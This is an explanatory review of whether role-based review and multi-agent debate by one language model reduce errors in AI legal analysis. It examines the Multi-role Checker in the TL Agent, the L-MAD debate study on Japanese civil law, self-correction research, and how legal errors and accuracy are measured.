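# Reviewing AI legal analysis with several roles played by one language model, and whether it reduces errors

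## How role-based review works and how to tell whether it helps

Role-based review is a procedure for checking a legal analysis written by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A model reads the draft several times, each time with a prompt that assigns it a different role, such as lawyer, investigator or member of the public, and writes comments in that role. A final role, the synthesising judge, reads the draft and the comments and decides whether to accept the draft or send it back for revision. The same underlying model, called the base model, often plays every role. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published system, in which a lawyer, a police officer and the general public comment before a chief justice decides.

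Courts have reason to want a check like this. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

In an invented example of role-based review, a toy supplier has a contract with a shop. Clause 9 reads: "Either party may end this agreement on 30 days' written notice, save that the Supplier may not end it between 1 November and 31 January." Clause 14 adds that written notice includes email. The supplier emails its notice on 20 October and asks a model when the contract will end. The model's draft answer is 19 November, thirty days later, which doesn't take into account the second half of clause 9.

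The lawyer role might correctly comment that 19 November falls inside the barred period, so the supplier cannot leave before 1 February. The investigator might object that the file holds an email but no signed letter, which leaves written notice unproven. That objection is wrong because clause 14 settles the point, and a judge who accepts it will add a new mistake to the advice. The member of the public might ask why any shop would let its toy supplier leave five weeks before Christmas. This question doesn't identify an error, but it leads a careful reader back to the right sentence. If the prompts contain only the draft and not the contract, every role will probably miss the exception, which makes it a shared error.

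### Two procedures that resemble it

Multi-agent debate starts from a question rather than a draft. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) followed the usual protocol, in which several model instances each answer alone, then read one another's answers and keep or change their own. After the last round, a majority vote decides the final answer. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to law by having three expert "personas" (roles) debate the yes-or-no question of whether a statute supports a given statement.

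In the other procedure, two instances act as advocates, one for answer A and one for answer B, and a judge picks between them. According to Ferreira and colleagues, earlier research found that debate helped most clearly when the parties had unequal information, such as when the advocates had read a document that the judge had not.

Results from these two designs bear only indirectly on role-based review. A vote can choose between the two possible answers to a yes-or-no question, but a finished memorandum may make thirty separate claims, any of which could be wrong, and the reviewer isn't told which to suspect. The advocate design starts with a disputed point that somebody has already found, whereas the whole difficulty in the toy contract is noticing that there is one. Advocate experiments can therefore inform the last step of role-based review, where the judge weighs arguments, but they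 don't show whether the roles would have raised the right argument in the first place.

### The kinds of legal error

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of legal AI systems into 27 classes, developed with legal practitioners. Five broader categories are enough to judge a reviewer.

Invented authority is a citation to a law or case that does not exist. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a citation to Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260. Misdescribed authority is a citation to a real source that does not support the claim, such as citing Article 1062 of the same code for the rule on joint marital debts when it governs joint marital property. Wrong page numbers and altered quotations also count as misdescribed authority.

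In at least one large count, language models misdescribed real legal sources far more often than they invented them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 numbered citations by 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to an existing norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. An automated grader classified the citations, and a three-person legal team agreed with 91% of its flags for bad citations. This difference matters when designing a reviewer because, as Verma (2026) points out in *Is this Citation on Point?*, a database lookup catches most invented cases, but catching misdescription requires someone to read the source.

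A draft misreads a rule when it states the rule's content wrongly. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a person can be bound under Chinese law by someone who merely appeared to be their agent, if the other side relied on that appearance reasonably and in good faith. A draft that says proof of "fault" is required has misread this rule. A draft misses an exception when it states the rule correctly but leaves out a case that is treated differently. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example from American procedure, in which an answer cites the federal rule that sets 30 days for an appeal but omits the neighbouring paragraph that allows 60 days when the United States is a party. The citation is genuine and on topic, so a quick check would pass it. Misstated facts include invented ones, such as a divorce "by agreement" that appears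 nowhere in the file, and omitted ones, as when a draft leaves out that the defendant is a state official and so doesn't address bribery.

All five concern the premises of an argument. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) separates such errors of law and fact from errors in the conclusion, since a draft can state everything correctly and still infer the wrong result. A reviewer can see a faulty inference in the draft itself, but generally can't see the other kinds of error there. To find those reliably, the reviewer needs the case file, the full text of the rule or a legal database, which giving the model a new role does not provide.

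### What to measure

Final accuracy, the share of cases that end with the correct answer, is the most common measure and the easiest to misread, because a correct answer can rest on faulty reasoning. Zhou and colleagues examined the reasoning behind correct answers to objective questions on Chinese law and found at least one error of substantive law in 68% of them. That figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary work, because they kept only closed questions that six other models had failed on every attempt, and they used an automated judge that agreed with legal experts about 87% of the time. Still, a review that improved the reasoning without changing the answers would not raise final accuracy. They tested only single systems and left role-played debate for later work.

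Two further measures describe the reviewer itself. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real errors it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items it objects to. The two tend to rise together. Verma took citations from US court opinions, altered some of them, and asked models whether the cited source supported the sentence. When only the page number was wrong, GPT-4o flagged 60.6% of the bad citations and 34.9% of the sound ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of the bad and 4.1% of the sound. Suppose a document has 100 citations, ten with wrong page numbers. At those rates, GPT-4o would find about six of the errors and object to 31 good citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 would find about four and raise about four false alarms. GPT-4o might be preferable if a paralegal has time to check each objection, but Claude Opus 4.6 is safer if a synthesising judge revises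 the draft automatically.

Assessing how the judge handles objections requires counting both the wrong answers the review corrected and the right answers it made wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models criticised and revised their own answers. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong. Accuracy only fell from 35.0% to 34.5%, which doesn't show that about one answer in four had switched between right and wrong.

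The same count explains why review becomes harder to justify as drafts improve. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right at the start, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the review corrects, and *m* the share of right drafts that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *am*,

which is a gain only while *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *m*). Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a method in which the model writes and answers checking questions about its own answer. It corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. Those rates put the break-even point at about 84%; a model that was right more often than that would lose by the review. The calculation assumes that the rates stay fixed as drafts get better, which they may not, and the questions were general ones, none of them legal.

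### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

In role-based review with one base model, the model looks for faults in its own work. Good evidence from 2023 showed that models of that time did this badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, without any outside feedback on whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the models never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

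Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed that doubt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models, including some without special training in reasoning, recovered within a single answer from errors planted in their working. Stav and colleagues found that revision helped on every benchmark when they pooled their five models. The gains were most consistent on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where revision spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. Gemini Pro, the strongest model they tested, had less room to improve. On the questions where Claude Haiku 4.5 had not improved, Gemini Pro's score rose from 84.0% to 85.1%, which was not statistically significant. Tie and colleagues also saw only marginal gains in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and suggested that these models already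 correct themselves along the way. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, offers another explanation, that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of mathematics problems and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and corrected 16.7%. However, each model was given 500 problems, so the DeepSeek correction rate is based on only about 30 errors.

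In all these experiments, a model reviewed its own finished answer, without roles and on tasks outside law. Stav and colleagues found that gains were larger on tasks whose answers a model can check against explicit criteria, and this is the finding most likely to apply to legal drafts. For example, a reviewer that has the text of clause 9 can check whether it contains an exception. The reviewer has less to check against when the question is whether a bargain is so harsh that a court would refuse to enforce it, because that is a matter of judgement.

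One result supports using roles. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models a wrong claim either as part of their own reasoning or, in identical words, labelled as a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In a mathematics test, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 60% of the time when it came from a user. Rejections rose significantly under at least one label in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models, one of which already rejected 76.7% of the claims in its own reasoning. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right result without saying so. A reviewer may therefore object more readily when it receives the draft as someone else's text, but this requires only a change of label, so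 a reviewer with no assigned profession could have the same advantage.

### Fair comparisons

A test of role-based review should compare it with at least three baselines. The first is a single unreviewed answer, which is needed to tell whether the review changed anything. The second is a plain request to check the work, because a panel may beat a single answer only because the work was checked again. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of debate, a small model called Ministral-3-8B solved 24.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems alone, 20.7% after debating with copies of itself, and 48.3% when each copy rechecked its own work. Rechecking used less than half as much computation as the debate.

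The third method to compare against is repeated sampling with a vote, or self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Any procedure that produces nine answers has nine chances to avoid a careless slip, whether or not the participants talk to each other. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small models on four automatically scored tasks. Mean accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for a debate of three instances over three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote over nine independent answers. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had found a wider gap with one model, which scored 83.0% with debate and 88.2% with a vote over the same number of responses. However, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) puts debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

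A comparison at equal compute also needs to specify whether it counts only the text generated or all the text processed. The debates and votes that Ferreira and colleagues compared generated almost the same amount of text, but the debates involved processing 3.4 times as much in total because every participant had to reread the others' answers. Legal experiments have often matched compute less closely. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, compared debates among three personas over several rounds with a vote over just three samples.

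A vague first prompt can also make review look more helpful than it is. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task on which an earlier team had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. The reviewer's prompt had stated requirements that the writer's prompt left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the initial text scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. In the toy contract, the comparison would be unfair in the same way if the lawyer role were told to "look for exceptions" and the drafter were not.

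Voting has to be adapted before it can be compared with review, because written analyses have no most common version to count. A tester could count votes on the conclusion alone, 19 November or 1 February. Or the tester could run one plain reviewer four times, which takes as many calls as three roles and a judge, and keep the objections that appear more than once. If the lawyer, the investigator and the member of the public find no more genuine errors than the repeated plain reviewer does, at a similar rate of false alarms, then the benefit comes from the extra reading rather than the roles.

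## Review by a lawyer, a police officer, a member of the public and a judge

Shen and colleagues built their panel of roles, the Multi-role Checker, as one tool of the TL (transparent law reasoning) Agent, a system for analysing Chinese criminal cases. The agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The checker reviews the agent's unfinished draft of the facts and supporting evidence, rather than a legal opinion.

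### From a case description to a tree

The agent starts with a long description of a real case from China's public database of court judgments and has to turn it into a tree. Pieces of evidence, such as a witness statement or a forensic report, are at the bottom. Each piece supports an intermediate fact, for instance that the defendant hit the victim with a steel bar. The intermediate facts together support the final fact that decides the case.

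Many of these steps also need an assumption about how people behave. Shen and colleagues call such assumptions "experiences" and require the agent to write them down. In one of their homicide cases, the defendant heard the victim still making sounds and cut the victim's neck again. To infer intent to kill, a court has to assume that a person who attacks again after noticing signs of life wants the victim dead. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but courts also rely on much weaker ones.

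Shen and colleagues' main example of a weak generalisation comes from an English case. On 9 January 1923 the authorities hanged Edith Thompson and her younger lover, Frederick Bywaters, for the murder of her husband Percy. There was no direct evidence that she had asked Bywaters to kill him. There was evidence of the affair and of frequent letters, and the two might have met before the crime. By Shen and colleagues' account, the finding that she was guilty relied on an assumption that the older person in a couple tends to dominate. Later commentators assumed that women are less inclined to dominate, and concluded from the same evidence that she had not incited him. Both generalisations are weak grounds for hanging someone. If a judgment leaves such an assumption unstated, its readers can't see what the conclusion depends on.

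The task has three scored parts: stating the facts, linking evidence to them, and writing the assumptions. Law students annotated 453 cases to supply reference answers, and 100 of these cases form the test set. A test case averages about 39 pieces of evidence, six facts and 45 assumptions.

The agent establishes the facts but does not go on to choose a statute and apply it to them. The experiment therefore covers only two of the error types classified earlier, misstated facts and faulty inferences from evidence. It does not test whether a panel of roles would catch an invented citation, a misread rule or a missed exception.

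### How the checker works

The agent runs in a loop. At each step, the base model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool and uses the result to decide what to do next. Some tools extract facts or evidence, while others supply legal definitions or find similar labelled passages. A reflection tool revises the current result using the other tools' output. The checker is also a tool, so the model chooses whether and when to call it.

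A call begins with an issue, a question the agent raises about its result so far. In another homicide case, for example, the agent wrongly listed the defendant's surrender to the police among the facts of the crime. A useful issue would have been whether every listed fact concerns the killing itself.

The base model then receives three separate prompts, one for each role. Each contains the overall objective, the issue, the text under discussion and a description of the role. The lawyer is a professional who knows the statutes, the case law and the courts' interpretations, and can predict legal consequences. The lawyer must assess whether the text is "correct and reasonable", locate any mistake and explain why it is wrong. Shen and colleagues present this prompt as the basic format for all three roles. It doesn't include the other roles' comments, so the roles cannot influence one another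 as they do in debate.

A fourth prompt assigns the model the role of a neutral judge who weighs evidence well. The judge receives the same material and the three comments, labelled as the perspectives of the police, the lawyer and the people, and must give a final decision. The prompt does not require the judge to rule on each objection separately or to check an objection against the case file before accepting it. The agent then uses the decision when choosing the next step.

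Each issue therefore takes four model calls, on top of those that raise the issue and revise the result. Shen and colleagues do not report how many issues the agent raised per case, so the total number of calls the checker needs is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the roles received the case description. The prompts have one slot for the text under discussion and none for the case description. In the agent's main prompt, the slot for the objective also carries "relevant textual content", and the roles may have received the case description that way. If they did not, they could have noticed an odd or badly supported entry in the agent's list, but they could not have found a witness statement that the agent had left out.

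Shen and colleagues also describe the checker in two incompatible ways. The account above follows their appendix and the printed prompts. In their main text, roles "such as lawyers, judges, and police officers" discuss the issue and then vote on whether the agent has done its work well. That version does not mention the public, and the judge is one voter among several. The difference would matter if only the lawyer spotted a real error, because the objection would be outvoted, while a judge who reads the reasons could still act on it. But a judge can also be persuaded by a single bad objection that a majority would have rejected.

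### What each role was meant to add

The lawyer's purpose is clear from the prompt. One of the agent's published mistakes is the kind a lawyer ought to catch. The agent listed as evidence a passage in which the court discussed two witnesses' testimony, but the court's discussion, unlike the testimony itself, is not evidence.

Shen and colleagues don't publish a prompt for the police officer or the member of the public, or explain why they chose either role. A police officer presumably knows how investigators collect evidence and what a given test can prove. The project's aims suggest a reason for including a member of the public. Shen and colleagues want courts to expose their reasoning to "social supervision", partly to limit prejudice and partly to earn public trust. They also define the "experiences" in the tree as an understanding of human behaviour, social norms and practical reasoning.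 Ordinary people know at least as much about these things as lawyers do, which is also a traditional argument for juries.

A second example from the same work is the strongest argument for including a lay observer. In a well-known lawsuit in Nanjing, a judge reasoned that only the person who had caused a stranger's fall would help the stranger up. Shen and colleagues call the outcome a miscarriage of justice. People need no legal training to see the flaw, since anyone who has helped a fallen stranger knows that the assumption is false. A lawyer reading the judgment might focus on the burden of proof and miss it.

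The Thompson case is less encouraging. A member of the public asked about it in 1923 might well have agreed that the older partner dominates, or have offered the opposite stereotype about women with equal confidence, so lay opinion can confirm a prejudice as easily as expose one. A lay reader may also object to a correct statement of the law because it is surprising, which gives the judge false alarms to sort out. The checker's "public" is also GPT-4o-mini, the same model that wrote the assumptions, with a different role description.

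Shen and colleagues did not measure the effect of the member of the public, or of any other single role. A simple test would have been to remove that role, keep the others, and count how many bad assumptions remained.

### What changed when the checker was removed

Shen and colleagues tested the checker as a whole with an ablation. They ran the agent on ten cases, a random 10% of the test set, with all its tools and then with one tool missing at a time. All these runs used GPT-4o-mini.

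The scores for evidence count links between a piece of evidence and a fact. Precision is the share of the agent's links that also appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference links that the agent found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ROUGE, the score for facts and assumptions, measures how many words the agent's text shares with the reference text. All figures in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100, and a dash marks a score that Shen and colleagues did not report.

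| Version of the agent | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Evidence F1 | Fact ROUGE-1 | Assumption ROUGE-1 | Assumption ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 8.38 | 39.48 | 13.83 | 37.92 | 31.92 | 9.32 |
| Without the Multi-role Checker | 6.23 | 37.67 | 10.69 | 36.83 | 31.94 | 10.03 |
| Without Legal Knowledge | 8.35 | 37.23 | 13.64 | 35.70 | 30.56 | 8.68 |
| Without Knowledge Search | 6.93 | 38.12 | 11.72 | 35.65 | – | – |
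| Without Pattern Match | 7.65 | 38.44 | 12.76 | 37.65 | 31.33 | 9.46 |
| Without Emotion Check | – | – | – | 37.12 | – | – |

Removing the checker lowered F1 for evidence by 3.14 points, more than removing any other tool in the test. For every 100 links in the reference answers, the full agent proposed about 471 links and got 39 right. Without the checker, it proposed about 605 and got 38 right. The checker therefore reduced wrong links by about a quarter, while the number of correct links stayed about the same.

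A reviewer could plausibly have this effect. The agent tended to link evidence to facts whether or not the evidence supported them, and a reviewer can remove many of the bad links by checking for that support, without knowing anything the agent did not. Recall did not fall, so there is no sign that the checker removed many good links, although gains could have offset losses. Even with the checker, about eleven of every twelve links were wrong according to the reference answers.

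For facts, the tools that supply knowledge mattered more than the checker, a panel of three roles and a judge. ROUGE-1 fell by 1.09 points without the checker, by 2.22 without Legal Knowledge, which provides definitions, legal provisions and examples, and by 2.27 without Knowledge Search, which retrieves similar passages. Removing Emotion Check, which only labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, lowered the score by 0.80 points, not much less than removing the checker. The order was different for evidence, where removing Legal Knowledge lowered F1 by only 0.19 points, although Shen and colleagues write that performance declined significantly across all tasks without the knowledge tools.

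The checker made no measurable difference to the assumptions. Removing it raised ROUGE-1 by 0.02 points and ROUGE-2 by 0.71, and lowered ROUGE-L, a third variant, by 0.16. A member of the public should have helped most with this part of the task, so the result counts against the lay role, but only weakly, because ROUGE is badly suited to judging assumptions.

### Why word overlap is a poor measure of legal error

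ROUGE comes from research on automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words that two texts have in common, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ROUGE-1, the F1 version that Shen and colleagues used comes to

2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference).

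Suppose the reference reads "Edith encouraged Bywaters to kill her husband." The output "Edith never encouraged Bywaters to kill her husband" contains all seven words of the reference plus one more, so it scores 14/15, or 93 out of 100. "Thompson urged her lover to murder Percy" shares only "her" and "to" with the reference and scores 4/14, or 29. The first output scores higher even though it contradicts the reference and the second agrees with it. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, where the first scores 77 and the second scores 0.

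Legal errors often come down to a single word, such as "not" or "unless", or to a date. Correcting it changes the outcome of the case but hardly changes the score. A reviewer can also lower the score without introducing any mistake by rewriting a sound sentence in plainer language, as a member of the public might.

The scoring of facts has another gap. The formula, as Shen and colleagues write it, compares each of the agent's facts with the closest reference fact and averages these best matches. Two of the agent's facts can match the same reference fact, so the score may not fall when the agent repeats one fact and omits another.

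One published example, a drunk-driving case, has an error in its reference answer. A breath test gave 106 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres and a blood test gave 123.49. The reference answer attributes the 123.49 to the breath test. The agent correctly attributed it to the blood test, but the difference in wording lowers its ROUGE score. This part of the task requires an assumption about human behaviour, but both answers only restate the test result and add that it exceeds the legal limit.

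Later work on legal systems has mostly turned to other measures. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) considers word-matching scores insufficient for civil judgments, which are open-ended and vary in structure. Chen instead uses a language model to grade the judgments against explicit criteria. *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated environment for legal agents, also uses a grading model. The grader is instructed to accept synonyms and a different order of points, and to deduct marks for errors of fact or law. Model graders also make mistakes, but they can detect when a word such as "never" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

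The evidence scores in the ablation don't have this problem, because they count links rather than words. They are therefore the more trustworthy measure, and the checker had its largest measured effect on them.

### How much the result can bear

Shen and colleagues conclude that judgement by several roles "significantly improves the accuracy of task results", but they report no statistical test, error bars or repeated runs. The base model ran at a temperature of 0.6, so its output varies between runs. The results of two versions of the agent would therefore differ somewhat even if the tool removed from one of them had no effect.

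The full results suggest how unstable scores from ten cases are. On all 100 test cases, Shen and colleagues report an evidence F1 of 16.53 for the complete agent, against 13.83 on the ten. The choice of cases moved the score by 2.70 points, nearly as much as the checker did. For facts, ROUGE-1 was 32.99 on the full set and 37.92 on the ten, a gap more than four times as large as the checker's effect. This comparison somewhat overstates the ablation's unreliability, because the ablation tested every version on the same ten cases, so hard and easy cases affected each version alike. Shen and colleagues do not give scores for each case, which would show whether the checker helped in nine out of ten or whether one unusual case produced most of the difference.

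Even if the gain is real, the experiment cannot show that the roles caused it. Removing the checker eliminates both the four roles (lawyer, police officer, member of the public and judge) and four extra readings of each issue. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a reviewer that has no assigned role and is called equally often, which Shen and colleagues did not run.

Shen and colleagues left the agent's reflection tool in place throughout because the agent could not produce output in the right format without it. The version without the checker was therefore already reviewing its own work in a generic way, and adding the checker still improved evidence F1. This strengthens the case for the checker, although the two versions did not receive the same number of checks.

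A much simpler change had a larger effect on another model. On the same ten cases, GPT-4o without any agent had an evidence F1 of 5.12. When Shen and colleagues added three worked examples to its prompt, the score rose to 13.85, almost exactly that of the full agent on GPT-4o-mini. They do not report a score for GPT-4o-mini with worked examples, so the checker may have been partly making up for instructions that were unclear about what counts as evidence. Huang and colleagues found the same confusion between the effect of review and that of a better first prompt in a writing task.

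The choice of base model also limits the result. The agent scored 20.08 on evidence with GPT-4o, but nobody reported a score for that version without the checker. Models have improved a lot since 2024. A stronger one would presumably propose fewer baseless links, leaving a reviewer less to remove, but it might also review better. The ablation can't show which effect is larger.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly investigated the reasons for their system's results. They have released the agent's code, the test cases and the scoring scripts, so others could investigate at modest cost. A useful experiment would run all 100 cases several times, with the full panel and with each role removed in turn. It would also have a lawyer read a sample of the changes, because the automatic scores don't count legal errors.

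### Later work on related designs

No such experiment appears to have followed, from the same group or anyone else. *MASLegalBench* (September 2025), a set of tests for legal AI systems made up of several agents, noted that few studies had tried such systems on legal tasks and that suitable ways to evaluate them were missing. Much of the work since then has used roles to decide a case rather than to check a draft. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes a system by Jiang and Yang in which agents with different roles reason about a case separately, then discuss it until they agree on a judgment.

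SimCourt, a larger project of this sort, simulates a Chinese criminal trial from the identification of the parties to the defendant's final statement, after which the judge writes the judgment. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agents System* (2026) reports that these simulations improved predictions of prison terms, probation and fines. An earlier version, *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025), gave every courtroom role search tools for statutes and past cases, which the Multi-role Checker's printed prompts do not mention. But SimCourt's roles have no draft to correct, so its better predictions are weak evidence of how many errors a panel would find in one.

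The idea of a lay panel for legal advice also appears, though only as a proposal, in *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of systems in which models evaluate other models. The survey suggests that a panel of AI "jurors" might check a model's tax advice against the tax code. These jurors would differ from a member of the public relying only on common sense, because they would have the text of the law.

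## Three personas debating questions of Japanese civil law

Nguyen and colleagues built L-MAD (Legal Multi-Agent Debate) to test whether several copies of a language model answer legal questions better by debating them, and published their results in July 2026. L-MAD gives its debaters the text of the law, whereas the printed prompts of the Multi-role Checker contain no statutes. The study tested debate over an answer, not review of a finished draft. One of the three debaters plays a judge, but it argues and votes alongside the others rather than acting as a synthesising judge.

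### The questions

Each question pairs one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code with a statement, and the model must answer whether the articles support the statement. Article 9, for instance, allows a transaction made by an adult under guardianship to be cancelled, unless it is a purchase of daily necessities or another everyday act. It is paired with the statement that a guardian may cancel the ward's purchase of daily necessities, so the correct answer is no.

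The questions come from Japanese bar examinations and were used in COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing. Nguyen and colleagues used three test sets, with 82 questions from 2025, 73 from 2024 and 109 from 2023. About half the answers are yes, so guessing scores about 50%. The organisers supply the relevant articles, usually one per question, so the task tests whether a model misreads a rule, misses an exception or draws the wrong conclusion, but not whether it invents authorities. Such mistakes are common even when the model has the right article. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a model specialised in Japanese law, reports 80.6% accuracy on 511 older COLIEE statements when the model had the right articles, and 64.8% when it answered from memory.

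### Three personas and two ways to decide

Nguyen and colleagues give prompts for three personas, all played by one base model. The Attorney must prove that the article supports the statement, the Lawyer must prove that it does not, and the Judge must weigh their arguments, check them against the Code and give a verdict. In the printed debates, the agents speak in turn, and each says whether it agrees before giving its own answer. They can read only the messages from the two most recent turns.

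Under forced consensus, the debate continues until all three agents agree. If they reach the turn limit first, agreement between two is enough. Under ranked voting, they debate for a fixed number of rounds, such as three, and then each agent ranks the candidate answers. The answer with the best combined ranking wins. If the only candidates are yes and no, this is an ordinary majority vote.

The printed prompts seem inconsistent with the results. If the Lawyer always argued for no and the Attorney always argued for yes, every vote would split two to one. But about three-quarters of the votes by mid-tier models were unanimous, and in all four debates that Nguyen and colleagues print, all three agents agree in every round. The main text, unlike the prompts, describes automatically generated experts who respond to one another neutrally. Either the experiments used those personas, or the advocates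 abandoned their sides. L-MAD is therefore weak evidence about advocates who stay opposed.

### Which models gained

The experiments used four open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Three are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, and the fourth is Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. The first number followed by "B" in each name below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

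Nguyen and colleagues compared the debates with four single-model methods: a plain question, a prompt to reason by issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC), a prompt with six worked examples, and a vote over three samples. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across the three test sets.

| Model | Plain question | Best single-model method | Debate with consensus | Debate with ranked voting |
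|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.86 | 83.52 (worked examples) | 88.46 | 84.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.59 | 82.97 (vote over samples) | 87.23 | 89.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.20 | 89.98 (vote over samples) | 88.56 | 85.20 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.88 | 73.10 (vote over samples) | 64.53 | 68.53 |

The paper's main claim is that L-MAD improves on strong single-agent baselines "by up to 8%". The closest match in the results is a 7.78-point gain for Qwen3-8B with voting, but that is measured against asking the plain question, the weakest kind of baseline. Compared with the best single-model method, Qwen3-8B gained 6.40 points and Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 4.94. The other two models lost accuracy under both rules. Under the better rule for each, Qwen3-32B lost 1.42 points and Llama3.1-8B lost 4.57.

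These percentages come from only 264 questions. Qwen3-8B answered 234 correctly with voting and 219 with its best single-model method. Ten of the 15 extra correct answers came from the 73 questions of 2024. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 13 correct answers, spread more evenly over the three years. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance test.

The paper reports its scores as averages of three runs, but 21 of the 24 debate scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers, such as 78 out of 82 for 95.12%. An average of three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, as several of the scores for the plain question do. Most of the debate scores may therefore come from single runs, which would make them more subject to chance.

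Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result for Qwen3-32B to a ceiling effect, since that model already answered about nine in ten questions correctly. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had found something similar on general questions, using the debate design that L-MAD follows. Debate usually beat step-by-step reasoning by a single model with Llama 3 8B, but rarely with the 70B version. A larger model may be the simpler choice, since one plain answer from Qwen3-32B was right 89.20% of the time, almost as often as the best debate among copies of Qwen3-8B.

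Nguyen and colleagues recommend consensus for larger models and voting for smaller ones. They reason that capable agents correct one another when they have to agree, while weak agents adopt whichever answer came first. All four models fit the recommendation, but Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate on the plain question and did best under opposite rules, so ability alone does not explain the pattern. Kaesberg and colleagues found that voting worked better for reasoning tasks and consensus for factual knowledge. Legal questions need both, and a designer has no firm basis yet for preferring either rule.

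### Errors caught and errors copied

Two of the printed debates reach the right answer on questions that the single model got wrong in all three runs. One concerns people with restricted legal capacity, such as minors. Under Article 102, in the version published by Japanese Law Translation, such a person's restricted capacity is not a ground for cancelling an act they perform as someone else's agent, unless they act as the legal representative of another person with restricted capacity. The exception would cover, for example, a parent under a court-ordered restriction who signs a contract for a young child. The statement correctly said that cancellation was possible in such cases. The single model applied the main rule and answered no. In the debate, Agent 1 applied the exception and answered yes, and the other two agreed.

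In the second question, A and B own property together, A pays the management costs, and B transfers his share to C. Article 253 makes each co-owner pay in proportion to their share, and Article 254 lets a co-owner enforce such a claim against whoever acquires the other's share, so A can recover C's proportion from C. The single model applied only Article 253 and answered that A could not. Agent 1 combined the two articles, and the other agents again agreed.

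In the transcripts of both successes, the first agent to speak gave the complete answer before any other agent replied, and the others had nothing to correct. The discussion therefore cannot have produced the answers. Nguyen and colleagues credit a division of labour, in which one agent notices what the group has overlooked or adds a step to another's argument, but chance and the wording of the first agent's prompt are likelier causes.

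In the third debate, all three agents make the same mistake. Article 136(2) concerns the benefit of a deadline, such as a borrower's right to wait until the due date before repaying. A party may waive that benefit, but the waiver may not harm the other party. The agents had to judge the statement that a party *cannot* waive the benefit when doing so would harm the other side. The correct answer is no, because the article limits the effect of a waiver but does not forbid it. On the usual reading, a borrower may repay early but must compensate the lender for the loss. Agent 1 read the limit as a ban. Agents 2 and 3 agreed at once, and a second round changed nothing. The Multi-role Checker's separate prompts prevent this kind of copying, although its roles could still make the same mistake independently.

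In the fourth debate, all three agents switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Article 357 makes a creditor who holds land as security pay the costs of managing it, and the statement they were judging added "unless the contract provides otherwise". All three answered yes in the first round. In the second, Agent 1 changed its answer, objecting that Article 357 contains no such exception, and the other two changed theirs as well.

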